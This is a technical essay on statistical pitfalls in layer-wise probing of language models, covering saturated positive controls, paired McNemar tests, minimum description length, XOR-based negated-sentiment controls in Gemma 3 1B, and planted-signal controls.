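Perfect scores have sampling error too. If a probe's true error rate is $p$ and the test items are independent, the chance of no mistakes in $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score:

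$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a probe makes no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true error rate is about 6 per cent for 48 test items and 0.6 per cent for 500. (Dividing 3 by $n$ gives nearly the same answer.) With 48 items, a layer whose true accuracy is 97 per cent still has nearly a one-in-four chance of a perfect score, so a row of perfect scores can hide real differences. This may have happened with the nationality probe, which made no errors on the held-out set but had a cross-validated accuracy of 0.968. The study's other held-out scores would fit a set of 54 items, for which the bound is 5.4 per cent. The cross-validated error rate of 3.2 per cent is below that bound, so the two results are consistent.

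The formula overstates the evidence when items resemble each other. If a researcher generates 500 sentences from 48 templates, the test may contain little more than 48 independent items. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a study of whether language models represent the paths they do not choose, had a related problem. Its test items came in pairs with opposite answers. A probe that guesses each answer separately gets both right a quarter of the time, but one that always gives opposite answers gets both right half the time by chance. Sion therefore dropped the planned 25 per cent benchmark and based the test on averages over whole families of related items.

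Layers tested on the same items need a paired comparison. An item that is hard at one layer is often hard at the next, so the two scores rise and fall together, and only the items on which the probes disagree carry information about which layer is better. Suppose that one probe alone is right on $b$ items and the other alone is right on $c$, with $b$ the larger number. If the layers were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. The exact McNemar test therefore gives a two-sided p-value of

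$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}.$$

For example, suppose probes on two layers score 52 and 55 per cent on the same 500 items. If they disagree on 35 items, with the higher-scoring probe right on 25 and the other right on 10, a paired test gives $p$ = 0.017. If they disagree on 225 items, split 120 to 105, it gives about 0.35. An unpaired test uses only the two percentages, so it gives about 0.34 in both cases and would not detect the difference in the first.

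In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the McNemar test to compare models before and after removing one direction from their activations. On a task about the colours and materials in a described scene, one model fell from 150 correct answers out of 150 to 144. All six disagreements went the same way, so $p = 2 \times (1/2)^6 = 0.031$. With five disagreements, $p$ would have been 0.063. Similarly, if one layer has a perfect score, another layer must make at least six mistakes to differ from it at the 5 per cent level, however large the test set, so with 500 items the test cannot distinguish 100 per cent from 99 per cent.

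A bootstrap test can serve the same purpose. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) evaluated all its conditions on the same items, so it calculated the difference for each item and resampled those differences 10,000 times.

Studies that probe many layers also need to avoid reading too much into the highest score. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed the embedding output and all 48 layers of Gemma-4-12B as it processed recorded speech, using the same items and splits at every layer. Their probe for the speaker's recorded gender peaked at layer 8 with a score of 0.998, but every layer from 1 to 33 reached at least 95 per cent of that peak, and the final layer also scored 0.998. They warn that their peaks "should not be interpreted as uniquely optimal layers".

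With a very large test set, a difference of 0.1 points can be statistically significant, so the researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. A control that varies by 0.1 points provides little evidence about a claim based on a 15-point rise in the target.

### Test 3: would the control notice if every score came from one layer?

One test is to save one layer's vectors under every layer's name and run the control again. If the control still passes, it is too easy. It cannot support a claim about differences between layers, because it cannot detect when every result came from the same layer. The test is worth repeating with a few different source layers, and with the layers in reverse order.

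A control with a perfect score at every layer, like the digit control, always fails the test. A control whose score varies can pass only if the researcher has written down the expected curve. Without that prediction, the flat line from the corrupted run would look like an ordinary finding.

Many controls are too easy at some layers but not at others. The language probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance at layer 0 and nearly perfectly just after it. If a bug copied a later layer's vectors to every layer, the layer-0 score would jump to nearly 100 per cent and reveal the bug. If a bug instead swapped two later layers that both score close to 100 per cent, the scores would barely change. The gender probe on Gemma similarly would not reveal swaps among layers 1 to 33. A study should therefore report which layers its control can distinguish.

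A control must also pass wherever the study relies on a null result. The language probe's chance score at layer 0 would help expose a duplicated layer, but it is no reason to trust a null result for the target there.

Comparing the saved vectors directly takes less work as a way to find duplicated layers, and every study can include this check. It won't find layers that are distinct but in the wrong order.

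### Test 4: does a measure without a cap still vary?

One test is to replace accuracy with a measure that can keep improving after the probe stops making mistakes, and plot that measure against layer. If the new curve is also flat, the property is about equally easy to extract at every layer, and the researcher needs a different control. If the curve varies, the layers differ in a way that accuracy didn't show. The control is then too easy when scored by accuracy, but the same data might still work with the new measure, provided the researcher can predict how that measure should change with depth.

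Log loss is the simplest choice, because it measures how confident a probe is as well as whether it is correct. When a probe can separate the classes perfectly, however, log loss partly reflects the penalty on large weights. Another option is to train the probe on 10, 20, 40 and more examples and record how many it needs to reach 95 per cent accuracy. A probe may need 20 examples to reach that level on one layer and 600 on another, even if it eventually reaches 100 per cent on both.

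*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes to distinguish morally loaded sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, mean accuracy across the 16 layers reached about 95 per cent within 4,000 training steps and hardly changed over the next 33,000. Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the test activations and recorded the lowest tested level that pushed accuracy below 60 per cent. By this measure, late layers seemed to tolerate roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones.

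Most of that difference came from the size of the activations rather than from morality. Activations in the late layers were about eight times larger, so the same noise disturbed them less. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the noise to match each layer's activations, the ratio fell to about 2. The original measure also had its own cap, because the highest noise level was 10 and every layer that withstood it got the same score. Researchers who use such a measure need to check for differences in activation size and for a cap before interpreting its peak.

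Perturbing the model can also reveal differences that equal scores hide. Two models from the same family both started with perfect scores. When Zhang and colleagues removed a direction from the smaller model's activations, it fell from 150 correct answers to 144. The same kind of intervention reduced the larger model's score from 100 to 29 per cent. These are the models' own answers rather than probe scores, but they show how differently two models with perfect scores can respond to the same kind of change.

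### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that combines a probe's accuracy with the effort needed to reach it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, each of which takes one of $K$ values. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a short message if the labels are easy to predict from the activations.

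The version that is easier to implement, called the online code, works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the data into blocks that end at items $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. Alice sends the first block without any predictions, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per label.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
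4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block. A label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe assigned to it, so a confident correct prediction is nearly free and a confident mistake is expensive.
5. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total length of the message is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

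where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items.

Suppose 1,000 binary labels are divided into blocks that end at items 10, 100 and 1,000. At one layer, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 10 examples and 0.99 after 100. The message takes $10 + 90 \times 0.152 + 900 \times 0.0145 \approx 37$ bits. At another layer, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.95, and the message takes 143 bits. Both probes might classify every test item correctly after training on all 1,000 examples, but the message takes almost four times as many bits at the second layer.

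Voita and Titov tested the idea on ELMo with the part-of-speech task and random-label control task from Hewitt and Liang. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Accuracy, random labels | Length, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 173 | 96.3 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 96 | 91.9 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 115 | 89.4 | 717 |

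At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, which would suggest that the embeddings encode the random labels better. The description lengths suggest the opposite, since the random labels took 302 kilobits and the real tags took 173. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes and shapes of probe on this layer. Accuracy ranked the two sets of labels incorrectly for eight of the probes, and description length ranked them correctly for all ten.

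The comparison of layers 1 and 2 is closer to the problem of an easy control. Their accuracies on the real tags differ by 0.2 points, and which layer scores higher depends on the random seed. Layer 1 scored 97.48 and layer 2 scored 97.31 with one seed, but they scored 97.38 and 97.48 with another. The description length was about 20 per cent greater at layer 2 than at layer 1, and this ranking stayed the same across five seeds. The variational code, a second method that explicitly counts the probe's complexity, gave the same ranking of the three layers.

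Researchers still use the method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, includes a description-length probe and describes both codes. The method suits Test 4 well because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training. But it can saturate too. Alice always uses $\log_2 K$ bits for each label in the first block, so the total can't fall below $t_1 \log_2 K$. If the first block is enough to learn an easy property at every layer, the curve will be flat again, though using a smaller first block helps.

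Description lengths for the control and the target are also hard to compare. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, point out that a probe's loss depends on the complexity of what it predicts as well as on what the activations contain. Comparing the same control at different layers avoids this problem.

### How studies word the inference

No recent paper seems to report 100 per cent accuracy on every layer for a property it calls a positive control. Several papers describe a similar problem under other names and draw suitably narrow conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson treats the accuracy ceiling as a fixed feature of probing, and writes that "probing accuracy returns a flat answer" in cases where noise tolerance still reveals differences. Those differences are mainly between training checkpoints or training datasets rather than between layers.

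*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built mainly for Tamil, used a probe to identify which of 300 words a hidden state came from. The probe reached its ceiling within two layers in every trained model, "so the probe does not distinguish the models". For the same reason, it does not distinguish the layers above the second from one another.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It probes for the carries and digits in sums, and treats accuracy at or near 100 per cent as "an indicator for locating the critical layer(s)". This is reasonable when accuracy is low at earlier layers, because the rise then narrows down where the information becomes readable. A high score alone isn't enough, because if a property scored 100 per cent at every layer, the same rule would make every layer critical.

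### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A researcher probes five layers of a 24-layer model, using the average of each text's token vectors. The positive control is whether a text is in English or French, and the target is another balanced property with two values. The researcher trains the control probes on 1,000 texts and tests the probes for both properties on the same 500 texts.

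| Layer | Control accuracy | Control description length (bits) | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 41 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 37 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 36 | 0.71 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 38 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 52 | 0.66 |

For Test 1, a classifier that counts character sequences scores 1.00 on the control, an untrained copy of the model scores 0.99, and layer 0 scores 1.00. The control is too easy by all three comparisons.

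On Test 2, the probes make no mistakes at any layer, so there are no disagreements to compare. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.6 per cent for each layer, or 0.9 per cent for all five bounds to hold together with 95 per cent confidence. The control's true accuracy therefore varies by less than a percentage point, whereas the target's accuracy rises by 16 points between layers 6 and 12.

For Test 3, the researcher saves layer 12's vectors under all five names. The control still scores 1.00 throughout, so its scores can't reveal this mistake. The target's scores can if both probes read the same files and the splits and random seed are fixed, because five copies of one layer would then give the target the same score five times. The target's original scores vary, which rules out that mistake, but neither curve rules out layers in the wrong order.

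On Test 4, the description length ranges from 36 to 52 bits, so the language is harder to learn from layer 24 than from the others. The first four layers differ so little that the researcher should reorder the training texts and repeat the calculation before interpreting the differences. The minimum at layer 12 doesn't support the target's peak there, because nobody predicted that minimum and the ease of telling English from French has no known connection to the target.

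Language identification accuracy can vary across layers. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) probed BLOOM-560M for language using one randomly chosen token per sentence. Early in training, accuracy was uniformly high across layers, but later it fell in the middle layers and stayed high in the final ones. The invented control is too easy partly because it averages over every token.

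The target's results support a modest claim on their own. With 500 items and five layers tested, a score needs to be a little above 0.55 to count as better than chance, so layer 6 is inconclusive. The rise from layer 6 to layer 12 is significant regardless of how the probes' mistakes overlap. Layers 12 and 18 differ by only five items, too few for the McNemar test to detect at the 5 per cent level even if every disagreement goes the same way. Whether layer 24 is significantly worse than layer 12 depends on how many items their probes disagree on. With 75 disagreements, $p$ is about 0.005, and with 205 it is about 0.09.

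The study can report that, of the five layers tested, a linear probe read the property above chance at layers 12, 18 and 24, with an inconclusive result at layer 6. It can add that a language-identification control scored 100 per cent at every layer tested, which shows that the set-up can detect an easy property but is not evidence about where the target property becomes readable. It should not claim that the control "confirms that the property emerges at layer 12".

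## Building a positive control that depends on the layer

A positive control can test a claim about layers only if the researcher knows in advance why its score should differ between layers. Language identification usually fails as such a control because single words are enough to identify the language. A better control uses a property that no single word reveals but that becomes decodable at some layer above the embeddings.

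### Five requirements

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The researcher knows the right answer for every item without consulting the model | A low score may reflect bad labels |
| Simple features of the input do not predict the answer | The probe succeeds at layer 0 and the curve is flat |
| The researcher writes down the expected layer curve before running the control | Almost any curve can pass |
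| The control is about as hard to detect as the target | The control passes in a study that would miss the target |
| The control and the target use the same token positions, sample size and type of probe | The two curves may differ only because of the set-up |

The second requirement concerns only simple features, so the text can still contain the answer, and a researcher can still label it by reading it. A rule can be easy for a person to apply even if no linear function of the words can compute it.

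A researcher can predict the curve without specifying an exact layer. They might predict that the control starts at chance, passes 75 per cent by layer 6 and stays above it, as long as some results would count as a failure. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of the tests scientists use to accept claims, gives an example of committing to a failure condition in advance. On 1 September 2026, before the first run of one comparison, the researchers recorded that they would withdraw their claim if the comparison's confidence interval included zero. They changed parts of the analysis after seeing the first result but listed the changes, so readers can judge how much of the original commitment remains.

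The control should also become readable at a useful depth. In the earlier example, the truth probe is at chance up to layer 7 and succeeds from layer 8. A control that becomes readable at layer 3 can support the truth probe's null results at layers 3 to 7, but not at layers 0 to 2. An easy control, such as whether the statement contains a digit, can cover the lowest layers, so it makes sense to run both.

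Controls of different strengths can also complement each other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested whether a linear map correctly matches the activations of two protein models, and used two positive controls. One mapped a layer to itself, which cannot fail unless the code is broken. The other mapped a layer to the next layer of the same model, with a median $R^2$ of 0.73. The maps under study had a median $R^2$ of 0.47, so the adjacent-layer control is a better check of whether the test can detect matches of that quality.

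### Plain and negated sentiment in Gemma 3 1B

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, compared an easy property with a harder one in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model with 26 layers. At layer 0 and after each of the 26 layers, Leung trained a logistic regression on the average of the token vectors. The source is one researcher's blog post from June 2026, and it covers only this model.

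The easy property was whether a templated sentence contained a positive or negative adjective. Leung used 144 sentences for training and 48 for testing, balanced between the two classes, and kept the test adjectives out of the training set. The probe scored 1.000 at layer 0 and at almost every later layer, and between 0.96 and 0.98 at the deepest ones.

Separating the adjectives stopped the probe from memorising the test words, but it could still use the similarity between the embeddings of words such as "glorious" and "wonderful".

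For the harder property, Leung combined the adjective with negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of whether the adjective is positive and whether the sentence negates it, meaning that a sentence is positive when exactly one of these is true. Each class contains both kinds of adjective and both negated and plain sentences, so neither the adjective nor the negation helps predict the label by itself. Leung used 192 training sentences and 64 test sentences. The table gives his scores, with the number of correct answers calculated from the rounded figures.

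| Layer | Accuracy on negated sentiment | Correct out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 56 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 62 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 64 |

Accuracy then stayed level through the remaining layers. A classifier given only the list of tokens in each sentence scored at chance, and the shuffled-label control scored close to chance at every layer.

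### Why a list of words is not enough

A short proof shows why no linear function of word identities can compute this label. Suppose that "wonderful" adds $g$ to the classifier's score, "terrible" adds $t$, "not" adds $n$, and the rest of the template adds $c$. A positive total means that the classifier predicts positive sentiment. To get all four phrases right, it needs

$$
\begin{aligned}
c + g &> 0 && \text{(wonderful)}\\
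c + t + n &> 0 && \text{(not terrible)}\\
c + t &< 0 && \text{(terrible)}\\
c + g + n &< 0 && \text{(not wonderful)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the first two lines gives $2c + g + t + n > 0$, and adding the last two gives $2c + g + t + n < 0$, which is a contradiction.

The same argument applies to averaged embeddings, even though "not" makes a sentence longer and so changes the average. If both adjectives are single tokens, the two sentences in each pair have the same length, so dividing by that length does not affect the comparison between them. The plain pair still requires $g > t$, and the negated pair still requires $t > g$.

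The proof rules out a perfect score, but a linear function of the words can still get three of the four phrases right, for example by predicting "positive" for everything except "terrible". Its ceiling is therefore 75 per cent. Logistic regression nevertheless ends up at chance (50 per cent) on perfectly balanced data, because neither clue is correlated with the label and training loss is lowest when both have a weight of zero.

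Gemma's score of 0.73 at layer 4 is well above chance, but it is below this 75 per cent ceiling, so a function that never combined the two words could in principle reach it. Layer 5 is the first to exceed the ceiling, and a probe with a true accuracy of 75 per cent would get 56 or more of 64 sentences right only about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The scores at layers 1 and 3 are within sampling error of chance, so the dip at layer 3 needs no explanation.

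The upper part of the curve is less precise than it looks. Layers 6, 7 and 8 differ by at most two sentences, too few for a McNemar test, which requires at least six disagreements to show a significant difference. Layers 5 and 8 differ by eight sentences, all in the same direction, which gives $p = 0.008$. The control could therefore reveal a swap between layers 5 and 8, but not between layers 8 and 20. Leung notes that the plateau at 1.000 hides any difference in margin.

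The design alone predicts a chance score at layer 0 and a rise at some later layer. Another researcher could use Leung's curve to make a stricter prediction for the same model, such as a score below 75 per cent up to layer 3 and above 85 per cent from layer 6. Testing that prediction on new adjectives and templates would show whether the curve is stable enough to serve as a control.

### The selectivity peak

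Leung also reports that selectivity on plain sentiment peaked at 0.73, at layer 3. The probe's real accuracy there was 1.000, so the shuffled-label control must have scored 0.27 (13 of 48), far below chance for two balanced classes. A control at chance would leave a selectivity of 0.50, so the extra 0.23 can't be evidence about sentiment. When real accuracy is at the ceiling, selectivity varies only with the control's accuracy.

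A probe guessing independently on each sentence would get 13 or fewer right about once in 1,000 tries. Leung tested 27 layers, which makes one such result less surprising, but structure in the control is at least as likely an explanation as chance. Shuffled training labels usually match the true sentiment slightly more or less than half the time. If they match less than half the time, the probe may learn to predict the opposite of the true sentiment, because sentiment separates these vectors so clearly. It would then misclassify most of the test sentences, and similar sentences would tend to be misclassified together.

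Averaging over several shuffles avoids this problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on ten permutations across three model seeds. One task was parity, which extends exclusive-or to a longer sequence and is true when the number of ones is odd. The average control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 and showed no pattern across layers, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

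### Exclusive-or as a by-product

The exclusive-or curve may rise even if the model doesn't compute the label for a purpose. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to disprove the idea that language models make exclusive-ors of features readable even when they have no use for them, but the results supported it.

Marks took statements about the locations of cities, some negated, and put "Alice:" before half and "Bob:" before the rest. The probes used activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop that ended each statement. One probe predicted whether the speaker was Alice or the statement was negated, but not both. It's hard to see why a model would need this exclusive-or, yet the probes for exclusive-ors were perfect or nearly perfect in every case Marks checked.

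A simple construction shows how this could happen. Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and suppose that a model has one unit that detects when both are 1:

$$h = \max(0,\, a + b - 1), \qquad a \oplus b = a + b - 2h.$$

The second equation is linear in $a$, $b$ and $h$, so if a model already computes "both" for some other purpose, a linear probe can read exclusive-or without further computation by the model. Marks gives the example of a model that computes whether a first name is Michael and a last name is Jordan, because the combination identifies a particular person. For arbitrary pairs of features, many units that correlate weakly with the combination might together have the same effect. Marks found this the most plausible explanation but was unsure.

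*Compressed Computation* (2025) found a similar by-product in a toy network trained to compute many such "both" functions at once. A linear readout could recover exclusive-or from the resulting neurons, but it needed larger weights than a readout of a single input. In the reported readouts, the root of the summed squared weights was about 2.4 times as large for exclusive-or. A probe that penalises large weights will therefore tend to favour the single input. If exclusive-or is used as a control, a stronger penalty could make it first readable at a later layer.

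Other attempts in the same discussion gave weaker results. One commenter tested a different model on the exclusive-or of a speaker's name and the sentiment of a product review. The probes scored above 90 per cent on the separate features but no higher than 75 per cent on the exclusive-or, which is the most a probe can score without any combination of the features. Another commenter reported that Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, beat 75 per cent only at its last layer and at one point in training. Neither result shows that exclusive-or is readable in most layers.

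### What a randomised network can settle

To test whether the combinations were readable by chance, Marks repeated the experiment on a "reset" LLaMA-2-13B, made by shuffling the values within each parameter to destroy what the model had learned. Marks took the results as evidence that chance was not the explanation, but commenters noticed that some probes scored well below 50 per cent, which suggested a problem with the data.

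They traced the below-chance accuracy to the random split of a balanced dataset. Suppose exactly half of ten statements about India are true. If more of the true ones land in the training set, more of the false ones must land in the test set, so a probe that learns to associate India with truth will do worse than chance. Marks then reran the probes on 10,000 inputs of a different kind, mainly to check that this problem went away. Marks thought a proper test would need features that do not depend on single tokens and that a linear probe can clearly read.

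The reruns therefore don't show why the combinations are readable. One commenter doubted that a randomised network was a fair comparison, because a trained network might form general-purpose representations that support many distinctions it never uses. Another found that exclusive-or can be read even from random networks when their input contains many copies of each feature.

Leung's controls did not include a randomised network. Adding one would take some care, because his test adjectives never occur in training and the probe relies on trained embeddings to relate "glorious" to "wonderful". If the researcher randomised the embeddings too, the probe would fail on new adjectives whether or not the layers above could combine them with "not". A better control would keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers above, as Hewitt and Liang did with ELMo. The researcher should also check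 that the probe can still read the adjective's sentiment and the presence of "not" separately, because otherwise a failure on the combination means little.

If the randomised network gives a similar curve, the rise reflects how the architecture mixes words rather than anything the model learned about negation. A second comparison could probe the trained model for an arbitrary combination, such as sentiment and the speaker's name. If negated sentiment becomes readable several layers earlier than this combination, the model probably treats negation differently from an arbitrary pairing.

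The exclusive-or control can still be useful if the curve turns out to be a by-product. To check that a probing set-up distinguishes layers, the researcher needs correct labels and a reproducible curve, but doesn't need to explain why the property is readable. That explanation matters for predicting the curve in another model and for drawing conclusions about how the model handles negation.

### Following a variable through a program

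Code can also make an answer depend on several parts of a prompt. A prompt might set `a` to 4 and `b` to 7, then set `a` equal to `b` and end with a question about the value of `a`. The model must follow the assignments to answer correctly, because the last number written next to `a` is 4 and the correct answer is 7.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a task of this kind as a positive control on six models. They were studying cases where a probe finds the right answer in the activations but the model gives a wrong one. On the trials the models got wrong, the probe recovered the variable's value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as random guessing among the candidate values present. It also favoured the correct value over the most recent one by a factor of 5.5.

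Ravulapalli and Chadha describe the target as absent from the surface of the prompt. Their baseline of guessing among values in context suggests that the number may still appear there. If so, the prompt doesn't state which variable ends up with that number. The probe also never outperformed the model's output scores, which often ranked the right value second. The control therefore shows that their method can detect a tracked value, but not that the activations contain information that the output scores lack.

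Three other tasks show how hard it is to exclude surface clues.

| Task | What the probe found | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of a variable in real Python code | 2.8 to 3.7 times the rate of guessing from the whole vocabulary, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times that of guessing among values present | The prompt shows the likely answers |
| Contents of boxes after a series of moves | Original contents 0.54 to 0.87 of the time, current contents 0.00 to 0.29 | The probe reads the opening statement |
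| Output of a short function | Input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance, output at 2.7 to 5.1 times | Only 7 to 12 model errors, when the plan required 40 |

The result in the row for real Python code depends on the baseline. The probes look successful compared with guessing from the whole vocabulary, but they do no better than guessing from the values in the prompt. Some tasks without this problem had too few distinct answers, because their programs mostly returned values such as an empty list or true.

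Ravulapalli and Chadha give no layer curve for the Python control, so it still lacks the required predicted curve. A researcher could add one by varying the number of assignments between the original value and the question. If the model follows the assignments in sequence, the value should become readable no earlier with four assignments than with two. This predicts the order in which the values become readable, not the particular layers. A model might find a shortcut and resolve both chains at the same depth, so the researcher would need to test the prediction on one set of programs before relying on it with another.

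### Planting a signal

Researchers can also put a signal into the activations themselves. This gives them control over both the layer and the strength. Let $y$ be a random label of $-1$ or $+1$ that has nothing to do with the text. At layer $k$, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + y\,\alpha\,\sigma v,$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength. She then runs the rest of the model as usual and fits a probe for $y$ at every layer. Below layer $k$ the score must be at chance, so anything higher means a leak or a wrong layer index. At layer $k$ the score should rise with $\alpha$. Later scores depend on whether subsequent blocks preserve the signal.

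If the activations follow a bell curve along $v$, a probe that reads only this direction has an accuracy of $\Phi(\alpha)$, since the two class means are $2\alpha$ standard deviations apart. A strength of $\alpha = 0.1$ gives 54 per cent accuracy, and a test on 200 held-out items would detect the signal about three times in ten. At 0.25, accuracy is 60 per cent and the test would detect it nearly nine times in ten. To match a target that peaks at 71 per cent, the researcher would start with a strength of about 0.55.

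A real probe has to learn the direction from limited data, so it may need a stronger signal than this formula implies. The researcher should run the whole procedure at each strength and layer and record the weakest signal the probe reliably detects. Measuring strength in units of $\sigma$ keeps differences in activation size from distorting the comparison between layers, as they did in Reblitz-Richardson's noise test.

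*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used graded signals in this way, but in measurements taken over a network's training rather than across layers. After a negative result, the researchers added a known signal to their measurements at strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and reran the entire analysis each time. The test statistics were, in order, 0.161, 0.142, 0.176, 0.272, 0.346 and 0.325. They were reliably distinguishable from placebo runs only at strengths of 1 and above. On the study's calibrated scale, a strength of 1 was about 7.7 times the signal in the real measurements.

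The negative result is therefore evidence against a signal of that size or larger, and the researchers make no claim about weaker ones. The statistic fell from 0.161 to 0.142 when they added the weakest signal, and fell again from the second-strongest signal to the strongest, so it is better to measure the detection limit directly than to extrapolate it from one strong example.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* comes closer to a layer-wise positive control. The researchers intervened at layer 16, then refitted the probe at several deeper layers, changing only where it read the activations. As a control for each deeper probe, they ran 200 refits on shuffled labels, and none matched the real probe's margin over chance. This shows that a trace of the intervention remained readable after later blocks had processed it. Planting signals at several layers as well would show whether a probe is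 equally sensitive at each.

A planted signal only tests whether the probe is sensitive to signals of the same form. The signals described here lie along a single direction, so detecting them doesn't show that the probe would detect a property the model encodes along a curved surface or moves to another token. A very strong signal can also push the activations outside their normal range, where later layers may behave unusually.

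### Networks whose algorithm is known

When a network's algorithm is known, the researcher can tell where each step happens before fitting any probe. In the exclusive-or construction, for example, a linear probe can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy from $a$ and $b$ alone, but 100 per cent once the unit $h$ has been computed, so a layer-wise study should find the rise at that step.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this on a larger scale by turning short programs into the weights of a small transformer, so its users know which layer computes each variable. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models.

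A positive control that depends on the layer requires knowing which layer should first contain the state, and training a network on a task with known answers doesn't establish that. The networks in *Refit the Probe* learned to compute parity and track nested brackets, so the researchers knew the correct state after every symbol and could use it to label a probe's data. Those labels don't establish which layer should first contain the state.

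Known answers also help researchers find which part of a procedure has failed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested a method for simplifying models of physical systems on 24 systems with known solutions. The acceptance test passed all 24 solutions when the researchers supplied them, but only 17 when a search procedure estimated them, so the search caused the seven failures. In a probing study, a researcher could compare a probe given the correct direction with one trained to find it. A gap between the two would point to the training data or the fitting, not to missing information in the layer.

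Compiled networks are small and simple, so a probe that finds the right layer in one may still not be sensitive enough to find it in a large model, where other features interfere. Compiled networks are best for checking the method and the code, and should be used alongside a planted signal or an exclusive-or control in the model under study.

### When the control itself varies by layer

A test's sensitivity can differ between layers even when the procedure stays the same. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measured this for an ablation test, which removes part of a model's activations and records the effect on its predictions. The researchers first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When a feature is active, some tokens come next more often than usual. The researchers linked each feature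 to the token with the largest increase, measured as a ratio to its usual frequency.

The question was whether a feature affects predictions of that token in particular. For a feature $f$ and token $C$, they removed the feature's contribution and calculated

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of } (\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C})},$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in the model's loss where $C$ comes next and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase elsewhere. A feature passed if $S_f$ exceeded 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Of 405 features, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were about as active but linked to other tokens.

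The remaining 55 per cent might have no specific effect, or they might have one that the test failed to detect. To find out, the researchers ran a positive control. They calculated the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's score for $C$, then removed that direction instead of the feature. This should have harmed predictions of $C$ more than other predictions. The wrong-sign column shows how often it harmed predictions of $C$ less.

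| Model and layer | Positive controls detected | Wrong sign | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.42 |

Within Pythia-160M, the same test detected every control at layer 8 but missed about a fifth of them at layer 4, so some of the difference in the features' pass rates between those layers may come from the test. Dividing each pass rate by the control detection rate at that layer gives a rough correction, which raises layer 4 from 0.24 to 0.30 and leaves layer 8 at 0.54. Most of the gap remains, although the correction assumes that the features and the control directions are equally hard to detect.

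The detection rate of 0.07 at layer 8 of Pythia-410M has a different explanation. The control's manipulation failed, since removing the chosen direction had the wrong relative effect 93 per cent of the time. Although such a low rate would normally suggest a test that can detect almost nothing, this test could evidently detect some effects, because 42 per cent of the real features passed at the same layer, compared with 2 per cent of their matched controls.

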